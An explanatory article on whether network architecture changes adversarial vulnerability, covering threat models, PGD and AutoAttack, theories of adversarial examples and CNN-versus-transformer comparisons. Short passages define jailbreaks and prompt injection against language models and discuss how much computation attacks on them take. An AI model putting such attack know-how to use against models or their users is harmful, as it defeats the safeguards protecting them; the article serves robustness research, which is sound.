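# Does network architecture change adversarial vulnerability or only shift it?

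## What does it mean for one architecture to be more robust than another?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct or permitted outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers have studied it for more than a decade, at first mostly in image classifiers (programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes) and more recently in language models. A neural network's architecture is the fixed plan of its computation, which specifies the layers, how they connect, and what operation each performs. Training then sets the numerical weights. Whether tests show one architecture to be harder to fool than another depends heavily on what the attacker is allowed to do and on what else differs between the networks.

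### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong or forbidden output. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved every pixel value in a photograph up or down by the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The difference was invisible to the eye, but GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, changed its label for the picture. Such small changes work because they add up. If a unit computes a weighted sum of *n* inputs, with weights of average size *m*, and each input shifts by ε in the unfavourable direction, the sum moves by ε*mn*. Even for a thumbnail, *n* is in the thousands.

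Goodfellow and colleagues also pointed to an earlier finding that the same altered image often fools networks of different designs, even when they learned from different data. If these failures were specific to one design, they should not transfer so often. This is a reason to doubt that design matters much, but the images don't always transfer, so design could still make a considerable difference.

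Measuring a network's robustness requires a threat model, which specifies what an attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be to make the network output any wrong label or one particular label. A "white-box" attacker has the network's weights and knows how any defence works, while a "black-box" attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Image research usually assumes a white-box attacker, because a defence that depends on secrecy stops working once the secret is known.

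Within a threat model, robust accuracy is the share of inputs still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended output. Neither figure can be interpreted without the threat model, so a claim that one architecture is more robust than another is incomplete unless it specifies one. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns against comparing success rates across different threat models.

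### Measuring a small change to a picture

For images, researchers usually limit the attacker with a norm. The perturbation δ is a list of differences, one for each pixel value, and a norm boils that list down to a single number that must not exceed a limit ε:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Different values of *p* permit very different kinds of tampering. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives the limits below, which are common for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes. They apply to pixel values between 0 and 1.

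| Norm | What it measures | Picture | Limit on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest change to any one pixel value | a faint film of noise over everything | 8/255 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length of the whole change | a soft smudge, stronger in some places than others | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 | sum of all the changes | scattered specks, with most of the image untouched | 12 |
| ℓ0 | number of pixels changed | a few pixels repainted in any colour | varies |

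These limits allow such different changes that a network may withstand every change allowed under one and still fail under another. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 values (three colours for each pixel). Shifting every value by 8/255 is allowed under ℓ∞, but the shift has a Euclidean length of about 1.7 and a sum of about 96, far over the ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits. Conversely, an attacker can turn twelve values from fully dark to fully bright within the ℓ1 limit, and each of those changes is about thirty times what ℓ∞ allows.

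Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no norm matches human perception perfectly. Carlini and colleagues defend the norms on the narrower ground that any network failing against attackers limited by them will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers. Passing such a test does not show that a network is robust in general.

### One step of an attack, and training against it

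The standard white-box attack on images is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker starts from the network's loss *L*, a number that grows as the answer gets worse, and computes its gradient, which shows for every pixel value whether raising it would raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use this step for the ℓ∞ limit:

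$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, *y* for the correct label, α for the step size and *S* for the set of allowed perturbations. The projection Π moves any point outside the allowed set to the nearest permitted point.

In training on CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of size 2 and a limit of 8, on the scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. A red value of 120, for example, may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attack starts at a random point in that range, say 125. If the gradient for this value is positive, the attacker raises it to 127, and at the same time moves each of the other 3,071 values by 2 in whichever direction increases the loss. If the next gradient is also positive, the step gives 129, and the projection brings it back to 128. After seven steps, no value in the picture differs from the original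 by more than 8. Under ℓ2 the attacker would instead move along the gradient itself, scaled to a set length, and under ℓ1 would concentrate the change on the few values where the gradient is largest. The attack of Goodfellow and colleagues amounts to a single ℓ∞ step of full size.

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

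$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately for each training image against the current network. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on those attacked images. Their best CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. They called this significant but "still far from satisfactory".

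### What AutoAttack adds

A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, since a better attack might have succeeded. PGD can fail even on a network that isn't robust, partly because its step size is fixed. It can also fail when a network is extremely confident, because the computed gradient of its usual loss then rounds to zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a defence deprives attacks of useful gradients but the network still misclassifies some perturbed inputs.

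*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, to catch such cases. Two are versions of PGD with an automatic step size. One uses the ordinary loss, and the other uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's outputs. The third attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. The tester has nothing to tune, and an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

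Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. On one CIFAR-10 defence, for which the original paper had reported 31.4% robust accuracy, one of AutoAttack's two versions of PGD left accuracy at 89.5% and the other reduced it to zero. By contrast, an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, from 47.0% to 44.0%.

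AutoAttack is still a popular test of robustness, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it with the same four attacks. But Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test. Its attacks are fixed in advance, whereas Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with knowledge of the particular defence. Adaptive attacks are especially important for comparing architectures, because researchers developed the standard attacks on standard networks, and an unusual design may make those attacks work badly without being any harder to fool.

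### The networks under comparison

A convolutional network (CNN) slides small learned filters over the picture. Each filter responds to a local pattern wherever it occurs, and later layers combine these responses while the grid of positions shrinks. The usual example is ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. It then uses attention to relate the tokens. For each token, the network computes how much every other token should count and mixes in their contents in that proportion. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches, and a plain ViT keeps that number through all its blocks.

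Both kinds begin with a stem, the first layers that turn pixels into the features or patches the rest of the network processes. The plain ViT cuts the image into patches in a single step. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) also tried a convolutional stem, which shrinks the image gradually through several filter layers. Their comparison includes ConvNeXt, a CNN updated with design ideas from transformers, and a hybrid that keeps the ViT's constant grid of tokens but uses filters instead of attention. Hybrids like this are useful because they let experimenters separate design choices that usually come together in a CNN or a transformer. Two smaller components also matter: normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network, and activation functions, which apply a simple curve to each number.

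Most language models are transformers too. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network gives a probability for every possible next token, given all the earlier ones. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the probability of a whole response *y* to an input *x* as a product:

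$$f_\theta(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} f_\theta(y_t \mid y_{t-1},\dots,y_1, x)$$

The developer's instructions, the user's question and a web page the model has fetched all go into *x* as a single sequence of tokens.

### Why text has no agreed measure of a small change

Two kinds of attack on language models are common in the literature. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model produce output its developers trained it to withhold. Prompt injection plants instructions in text that the model should only read, such as an email or a web page, so that the model does something its user never authorized.

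Neither has an equivalent of the ℓ∞ limit. One reason is that readers can see any altered word or character, as *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) points out. Earlier researchers used substitutes for invisible changes, such as flipping one character or swapping in a synonym. Counting edits does not help much because, as Schwinn and colleagues note, edit distance fails to capture meaning. Inserting "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may replace every word.

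Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a deeper reason. For images, a norm limit is a proxy for the condition that the correct answer stays the same, since replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack. Jailbreaks don't need that condition, because the forbidden output is forbidden whatever the prompt. There is therefore no original input to stay close to, and the attacker may write anything. Researchers could impose an artificial limit, such as a fixed number of added tokens. Rando and colleagues favour studying well-defined problems of this sort, but find that the field has mostly avoided them.

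The missing limit makes language-model scores harder to interpret. Successful jailbreaks are harder to count than misclassifications because someone must judge whether the output is harmful, and researchers commonly leave that judgement to another language model. Prompt injection is easier to score, because a tester can check whether the model followed the injected instruction, such as sending an email. Searching for the worst case is also harder, since text comes in discrete tokens and an attacker cannot change a word by 2/255. Schwinn and colleagues point out that this difficulty removes a sanity check available for images. An image attacker with no limit can always succeed, for instance by submitting a plain grey picture, so a tester whose unlimited attack fails knows that the attack is faulty. In 2025, automated attacks on text often failed even without a limit, while human experts succeeded.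 A low attack success rate against a new language-model design is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than high robust accuracy is in vision.

### Where architecture ends and the recipe begins

The training recipe is everything about training other than the network: the data, the augmentation (random distortions of the training images), the optimizer, the schedule, the starting weights and the attack used in training. The recipe is distinct from the architecture in principle, but in practice each architecture tends to come with its own recipe, because researchers publish a network along with the settings that made it work, and others copy both.

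Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, found that earlier comparisons were unfair because they set ResNet-50 against a transformer with about 86 million weights, more than three times as many, and trained the two differently. Bai and colleagues matched the sizes and trained both networks adversarially on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They then replaced ResNet-50's activation function, ReLU, with GELU, the one transformers use. ReLU, which is commonly used in CNNs, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, with a sharp corner between. GELU is a smooth curve of nearly the same shape. The change raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 26.4% to 35.5%, level with the transformer.

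Bai and colleagues present this as a CNN adopting the transformer's training recipe, but an activation function is part of the network and is still there when the trained model is attacked. If we count it as part of the recipe, the nine points show that training explained the gap. Under the stricter usage, which counts it as architecture, the same nine points show that architecture matters a good deal, though the debate had been about a different part, attention.

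An established design comes with pretrained weights, an advantage that is easy to mistake for a merit of the design itself. Singh and colleagues started their stronger runs from networks that had already been through standard, non-adversarial training on ImageNet. They could use existing weights for the well-known designs, but they had to pretrain the versions with a convolutional stem themselves, which took a further 100 passes through the data.

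A fair comparison of architectures holds these things equal:

- Size, both in weights and in computation per image. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks of the same design withstood attack better.
- Clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered inputs. It sets a ceiling, since a network that already gets an image wrong cannot be robust on it.
- Data, including the data behind the starting weights. In the tests by Singh and colleagues, better starting weights alone raised a small ViT from 31.8% to 39.1% robust accuracy. The gap between that ViT and a ConvNeXt of similar size, both trained from scratch, was only 5.3 points.
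- Tuning effort, which is not the same as identical settings. The default set-up of Bai and colleagues worked for ResNet-50 but left the transformer at about 4% against a weak attack. When they introduced the augmentation gradually over the first ten passes, it reached about 44%.
- Strength of attack. Each design should face the same threat model, AutoAttack or something at least as strong, and an adaptive attack made for that design.

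No comparison can meet all of these conditions perfectly. Tuning effort has no unit, and two networks of equal size may not reach equal clean accuracy. As a practical workaround, Singh and colleagues train every architecture with several recipes and check whether an advantage holds across recipes.

### Change, shift and added cost

If a new design scores better in a comparison of this kind, it may have made a real change, meaning fewer failures across attack types. To test this, researchers can try the familiar attack, an adaptive attack, and unseen attacks (types the model was not trained against). The design should improve on all of them without losing clean accuracy. Singh and colleagues do part of this by training only against ℓ∞ attacks and then measuring robustness to ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks as well. A finding of real change is always provisional, because no finite list of attacks can show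 that no attack works. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal for this reason.

A change to a model shifts its vulnerability when it improves robustness to some attacks but reduces robustness to others. Testers can detect a shift by comparing the direction of the effect across threat models. The experiments of Singh and colleagues contain a clear case, although the change was to the training recipe rather than the architecture. Adding heavy augmentation to the training of a ConvNeXt raised its ℓ∞ robust accuracy from 41.6% to 46.5%. Its ℓ2 robust accuracy fell from 42.4% to 38.1% and its ℓ1 robust accuracy from 18.9% to 14.9%, losses that testing only ℓ∞ would have missed.

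An architecture can leave the same failures in place but make them take more effort to find. The test is to give the attacker more steps, queries or computation and see whether the advantage disappears. Researchers disagree about whether this extra effort counts as robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to find instead of one, "the robustness *has not increased*." Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues argue in *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) that making attacks take a lot of effort could protect a model as effectively as making them fail. They draw on computer security, which rates a system by its work factor, the effort needed to break it. They therefore measure how much computation an attacker uses before half of the attempts succeed. On one language model without safety training, three attacks all reached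 100% success within ten steps, but the computation needed to reach 50% ranged from about 9 to 59 trillion operations.

Both positions make sense for the problems they address. When a norm limits changes to an image, the question is whether an adversarial example exists within that limit, and slowing the search for one does not remove it. Attackers can write anything to a language model, so some successful prompt very probably exists, and the effort needed to find it is much of what a defender can hope to influence. But measurements of that effort cover only known attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that an attacker can develop a prompt on one model and reuse it on another with a fraction of the effort, though this succeeded only 15% of the time in their main test.

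## Does theory leave architecture any room to matter?

The main explanations of adversarial examples largely attribute them to the number of input values, patterns in the training data, or a shortage of weights, rather than to the network's layout. If one of these explanations were complete, two networks of the same size, trained the same way, would fail about equally often. But each explanation relies on assumptions, and architecture may matter where they don't hold.

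### Many small pushes in one direction

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks fail mainly because they behave too much like weighted sums. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours holds 150,528 values. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of them, with weights of equal size whose Euclidean length is 1. Each weight is then 1/√150,528, or about 1/388. If an attacker shifts every value by 4/255 in the direction that raises the score, the score moves by

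$$\frac{4}{255}\times 150{,}528\times\frac{1}{\sqrt{150{,}528}}=\frac{4}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 6.1$$

If each shift had a random direction, the shifts would mostly cancel, and the score would typically move by only about 0.016. On a 32-by-32 thumbnail, the attacker can move the score by a total of about 0.87. Whether a shift of 6.1 is enough to change the label depends on the gap between the classes' scores.

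This account implies that less linear networks should resist attack better. Designers chose components such as ReLU because nearly linear networks are easy to train, and Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb." They also tried a less linear design, the radial basis function (RBF) network, which compares the input with a stored template and gives a confident answer only when the two are close. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a one-step attack made this network misclassify 55.4% of images, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%. A more conventional network misclassified 89.4%, with 97.6% confidence.

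They could not turn this into a good deep network. Every version curved enough to resist attack also had high training error. The test was also weak by later standards. An RBF unit's response is almost flat far from its template, so the gradient there gives an attack little information, and some of the apparent resistance could have been gradient masking.

### Input dimension

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues extended the argument to deep networks and corrected it. With the usual starting weights, the damage grows only with √*d*, where *d* is the number of inputs, and not in proportion to *d* as Goodfellow and colleagues had expected. As in the example above, this is because the weights are set smaller when a unit has more inputs, so that signals keep their strength from layer to layer.

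For a small ℓ∞ attack, the loss rises by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, before training, this quantity follows the same rule in a wide class of networks:

$$\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1 \propto \sqrt{d}$$

The gradient sums contributions from every path between a pixel and the output. A wider layer creates more paths, but its weights are smaller by just enough to compensate. The layout therefore doesn't affect the result, which depends only on *d* for both convolutional and fully connected layers.

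The proof assumes ReLU activations and independent random weights, and it does not cover residual connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer unchanged. ResNet-50 and the standard ViT both have them, so the theorem leaves out the networks that researchers most often compare. Even within the theory, the method of shrinking the grid of positions matters, because average pooling, which averages neighbouring positions, gives smaller gradients than filters that skip positions.

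Training breaks the assumption of random weights, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to up to 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained CNNs with the same number of weights at each size. Clean accuracy stayed the same, but vulnerability still grew with √*d*. Stronger adversarial training weakened this dependence and eventually removed it, at about the point where accuracy began to fall. Since the CNNs all had very similar structures, these results are much better evidence that input dimension matters than that layout is irrelevant.

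Extra pixels are not always harmful. On one set of real 256-pixel photographs, adversarial training balanced accuracy and robustness better with the full-size images than with shrunken copies.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) also studies networks with random weights, and proves that deep ones have adversarial examples. These networks are untrained, so their vulnerability cannot come from the data. Training could in principle remove it, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that during training, gradients shrank on the training images and grew on test images. They suggest that away from the training data, networks may drift back towards their initial behaviour.

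### Fragile features in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put the cause in the data and in what ordinary training rewards. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average. It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst allowed change δ:

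$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

Suppose a faint texture has an average agreement of 0.5 with the label, and an attacker can shift its value by 0.8. The attacker can then lower the agreement to −0.3, which makes the texture evidence for the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so the network learns to use the texture anyway.

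To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 that contained mostly robust features. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and altered it until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both in nearly the same way. Networks given only ordinary training on the altered images were accurate on the normal test set and fairly robust. When they used an ordinary network to alter the images instead, the newly trained networks were accurate but had almost no robustness. Both results held when the newly trained networks had a different architecture from the network used to alter the images.

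They also made a training set that looks mislabelled. They perturbed each image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then labelled it as that class. For example, a picture of a dog might be changed invisibly and labelled "cat". Networks trained on this set still classified normal test images well, so the invisible changes must contain real information about the classes.

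On this view, different architectures learn many of the same fragile features from the same data, which would explain why adversarial images often transfer between them. An architecture could reduce vulnerability only by making those features harder to learn or use.

But fragile features may not explain every failure. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of a particular set of weights. Architecture has more room to matter here, since it could affect how many blind spots remain after training.

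Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, also find that training has more influence than architecture on how networks combine parts of an input. They measured how the joint effect of two image patches changes with the number of other patches visible. CNNs, vision transformers, text transformers and simpler networks all captured joint effects well when few or nearly all of the other patches were present, but poorly in between.

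They explain this by counting the ways to show the other patches. In an image of 12 patches, any pair leaves ten others. There is one way to show none of the ten and one way to show all of them, but there are 252 ways to show five, so the training signal varies far more when five are shown. Deng and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that favoured joint effects with few other patches present. They report that this made networks more robust but less able to fit complex structure.

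### How many weights does a smooth fit need?

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. A network with a small one cannot respond sharply to a small perturbation. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on this constant. If a network with *p* weights fits *n* training examples of *d* values each more closely than the noise in their labels should allow, then, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

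$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Merely fitting the data takes about *n* weights, while fitting it smoothly takes about *nd*.

The core of the proof assumes that the labels are coin flips. When the input dimension *d* is high, a function with Lipschitz constant *L* takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so the chance that one fixed function fits all *n* labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with *p* weights can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, so *p* must be at least about $nd/L^2$ for one of them to have a fair chance of fitting the labels.

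The law assumes that labels contain some noise, that weights are not astronomically large, and that the input distribution satisfies isoperimetry, which makes smooth functions nearly constant. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to other distributions. The limit on weights is necessary in general, since Bubeck and Sellke constructed a family of three-layer networks that violates the law by using a single enormous parameter. But Shmalo (2026) proved in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* that the law holds without this limit for two-layer networks with activations like ReLU, though with a bound weaker by a logarithmic factor.

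Bubeck and Sellke also compared the law with real data, though they call the comparison "highly speculative" because nobody knows the effective dimension of a set of images. They estimate that a robust network needs one to ten million weights for MNIST. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped to about 90% at roughly 200,000 weights and reached 95% at about three million. The estimate for ImageNet is 10 to 100 billion weights, while robustly trained networks at the time had at most about one billion.

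The law barely depends on how the weights are arranged. A filter weight that a CNN reuses across the image counts once, and depth has little effect if the layers' combined amplification stays moderate. Shmalo's bound depends on the number of distinct creases in the function, places where its slope changes abruptly. A convolutional layer with ReLU can have at most one crease per filter at each position, so the design again affects the bound only through a count.

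But the law sets only a minimum for sensitivity. Two networks with 25 million weights each have the same minimum, yet one may be far more sensitive than the other. The law also does not guarantee that a larger network will be smoother after training. It applies only when a network fits the noise in its training data, so stopping training earlier avoids its conclusion. Some architectures cap the Lipschitz constant by design, and the law implies that these need many weights to fit noisy data closely.

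Attention fits awkwardly into this theory. When Bubeck and Sellke work out the law for deep networks, they consider weighted sums followed by fixed activation functions, whereas attention calculates its mixing proportions from the input itself. As von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, note, self-attention in general has no finite Lipschitz constant. They replace that constant with the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the classifier changes its answer. For this measure too, a close fit with a large average distance requires about *nd* parameters. (Strictly, they prove it for finite sets of classifiers, with the logarithm of the set's size standing in for the number of parameters.)

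This result gives transformers the same kind of limit as CNNs. Attention lacks a Lipschitz constant only when inputs can be arbitrarily large. Pixel values are bounded, and attention's sensitivity is bounded over a bounded range, so the missing constant is not evidence that transformers are easier to fool.

### The shape of the decision boundary

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured trained networks directly. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest change that crosses the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class switches. They then searched for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, and continued until they had 50 directions.

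An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 misclassified every image after a change of Euclidean length 0.5, even in the tenth direction. After adversarial training, the same architecture kept 65.4% accuracy at that length in the first direction and 87.2% in the tenth. The distance to the decision boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions around an image rather than isolated pockets, as Goodfellow and colleagues had argued.

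Adversarial training also made the boundary flatter. This seems to conflict with the idea that networks fail because they are too linear, although a boundary can be flat even when the scores on either side of it are not linear.

To compare architectures, Paiton and colleagues repeated the measurements on WideResNet-70-16, a much larger network of the same family. After ordinary training, the distances to the boundary were nearly the same as for ResNet-50. After adversarial training, the larger network's boundary was farther away, but the two networks' adversarial-training settings also differed. Paiton and colleagues conclude that the settings mattered more than the architecture, and that both mattered much less than whether a network was adversarially trained at all.

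The last conclusion is well supported for these networks. Ranking settings above architecture is harder to justify, because it assumes that a design has as little effect under adversarial training as under ordinary training. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, however, ResNet-50 gained nine points from a new activation function under adversarial training. Both of Paiton and colleagues' networks are also CNNs, so we can't draw conclusions about attention from the comparison.

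### Which predictions can experiments check?

Experimenters can test the linear account by changing only the activation function. The account doesn't easily explain the nine-point gain, since GELU is about as straight as ReLU over most of its range. To test the effect of input dimension, they can replace strided convolutions with average pooling and vary the image size. The theory predicts that average pooling will give smaller gradients before training, but only an experiment can show whether any advantage survives adversarial training.

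Researchers can separate the effects of fragile features in the data from those of architecture by testing whether adversarial images transfer between networks. They can train each architecture several times on the same data, from different random weights, and test adversarial images made for one network on all the others. An image that fools every architecture points to features of the data. One that fools only the network it was made for suggests a flaw in that network's weights. If an image fools every copy of one architecture but no other architecture, the architecture itself is the likely cause.

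The law of Bubeck and Sellke is a theorem, so experiments cannot refute it, but they can test whether its assumptions describe real images. It predicts that sufficiently small networks cannot both fit noisy data closely and be robust, whatever their architecture. It does not rank networks of equal size, and none of the other accounts predicts whether a ViT or a CNN will be harder to fool after the same training.

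## Are vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks?

Researchers can't tell from theory alone which design is harder to fool, so they compare trained networks. In 2021 several groups reported that vision transformers were more robust than CNNs. Bai and colleagues then showed that a CNN with a different activation function could match a transformer. Researchers have since found better ways to train both designs, and neither has been consistently more robust.

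### The first comparisons

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, attacked publicly available networks, most of which had only ordinary training. Under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.001, a transformer called ViT-S/16 kept 48.1% robust accuracy on ImageNet, while a version of ResNet-50 kept 13.2%. The transformer had 49 million weights and the ResNet had 25 million, and the transformer's developers had first trained it on a larger collection of 14 million images. Each network's developers also chose their own optimizer, augmentation and training schedule. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, also reported an advantage for plain ViTs and for hybrids with convolutional layers.

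Extra data probably doesn't explain the gap, because two CNNs pretrained on even more images scored only 6.5% and 8.1%. But the gap narrows as the comparison becomes fairer. DeiT-S, a ViT with 22 million weights that was trained on ImageNet alone with strong augmentation, scored 30.2% in the tests by Shao and colleagues. When Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50 themselves, for the same number of passes through the data, the models scored 22.1% and 17.8% at this limit, which reduced the transformer's lead from 35 points to about four.

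The attack was also extremely weak. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, so saving the image in that format would erase it. At a limit of 0.01, still below the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 (about 0.016), almost every network scored zero.

Shao and colleagues attribute the ViTs' greater robustness to the kind of image detail they rely on. They split each perturbation into coarse patterns and fine, pixel-to-pixel patterns, then added each kind to the image separately. As the perturbation limit rose from 0.001 to 0.01, accuracy under the fine patterns fell from 47.7% to 3.3% for the ResNet-50, but only from 66.3% to 33.4% for a larger ViT. Under the coarse patterns, both models lost about 16 points.

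This is good evidence that these ViTs rely less on fine detail, but it doesn't show that attention is the reason. Swin-S, a transformer that starts from 4-pixel patches and computes attention within small windows, scored 7.9% at the 0.001 limit, less than the ResNet-50. MLP-Mixer, which has no attention but uses 16-pixel patches like the ViTs, scored 34.5%. Shao and colleagues attribute Swin's low score to its windows, but patch size would explain both results.

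Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, controlled the data better by comparing ViTs and ResNets pretrained on the same three datasets of about 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. The model sizes still didn't match, since their smallest ViT had 86 million weights and the nearest ResNets had 45 million and 207 million. The researchers also used networks already trained for two earlier papers, so they could not match the training settings themselves.

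Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested attacks that could change each pixel value by one step out of 255. Among networks trained on the smallest dataset, ViTs did better than ResNets of similar size. With the middle dataset, ResNets did better against a single-step attack and ViTs did better against PGD. They concluded that the two designs are "equally vulnerable" to PGD. Their better-known conclusion, that ViTs are at least as robust as ResNets given enough pretraining data, covers a broad range of perturbations, including natural ones such as blur and noise.

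They also found that the attacks hardly transferred between the two designs. Perturbations made for a ViT lowered a ResNet's accuracy by at most 2.5 points, and perturbations made for a ResNet lowered a ViT's by at most 0.6. More of these attacks should have worked on both designs if both had learned the same fragile features from the data. The two designs therefore seem to fail on largely different perturbations, even where they fail about equally often.

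### Matching size and accuracy

Bai and colleagues chose DeiT-S and ResNet-50 because they have similar numbers of weights (22 and 25 million). After 100 passes through ImageNet, they also had almost the same clean accuracy (76.8% and 76.9%). With ordinary training, the transformer had a small lead at a perturbation limit of 0.001, but AutoAttack reduced both models to 0% accuracy at the usual limit of 4/255.

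After adversarial training, DeiT-S led ResNet-50 by 35.5% to 26.4%, but replacing ReLU with GELU raised ResNet-50 to 35.5% as well. The activation function is part of the architecture, but *MIMIR* (2023), apparently referring to this experiment, states that CNNs can match ViTs if they have "proper hyperparameters".

Only changing the activation function, which is part of the network itself, closed the gap between ResNet-50 and the transformer. Adversarial training collapsed when ResNet-50 used the transformer's optimizer, AdamW, and became very unstable with the transformer's strong augmentation.

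Bai and colleagues also trained DeiT-S with the CNN's settings, which were a simpler optimizer (stochastic gradient descent, or SGD) and no strong augmentation. The scores below are for a 100-step PGD attack at 4/255.

| Network | Optimizer and augmentation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | CNN's | 32.3% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | CNN's | 40.3% |
| DeiT-S (GELU) | CNN's | 31.9% |
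| DeiT-S (GELU) | transformer's, with augmentation phased in | 40.3% |

The CNN leads by about eight points when both networks use GELU and the CNN's settings, but they tie when each has settings that suit it. Identical settings therefore do not guarantee a fair comparison. Shao and colleagues make this point in a later version of their paper to defend comparing networks that different developers had tuned separately. With either choice of settings, the transformer has no advantage over a CNN that uses GELU.

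Training settings did close the gap for another kind of attack, which pastes four textured patches over up to 10% of the picture. After their usual training, ResNet-50 kept 19.7% accuracy and DeiT-S kept 47.7%. Bai and colleagues suspected that DeiT-S had benefited from CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one training image into another. CutMix alone raised ResNet-50 to 49.1%, and adding RandAugment, which applies random distortions, raised it to 52.4%. Comparing the networks only under their usual training would have made the 28-point gap look like an effect of the transformer's design, when the CNN could close it with augmentation.

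### Difficult images without an attacker

Transformers did keep their lead under natural distribution shift, where test images differ from the training images but nobody has altered them to fool the network being tested. Bai and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-A, which contains unaltered photographs that are hard to classify; ImageNet-C, which adds effects such as blur, noise and fog; and Stylized-ImageNet, which removes the usual textures but keeps the shapes.

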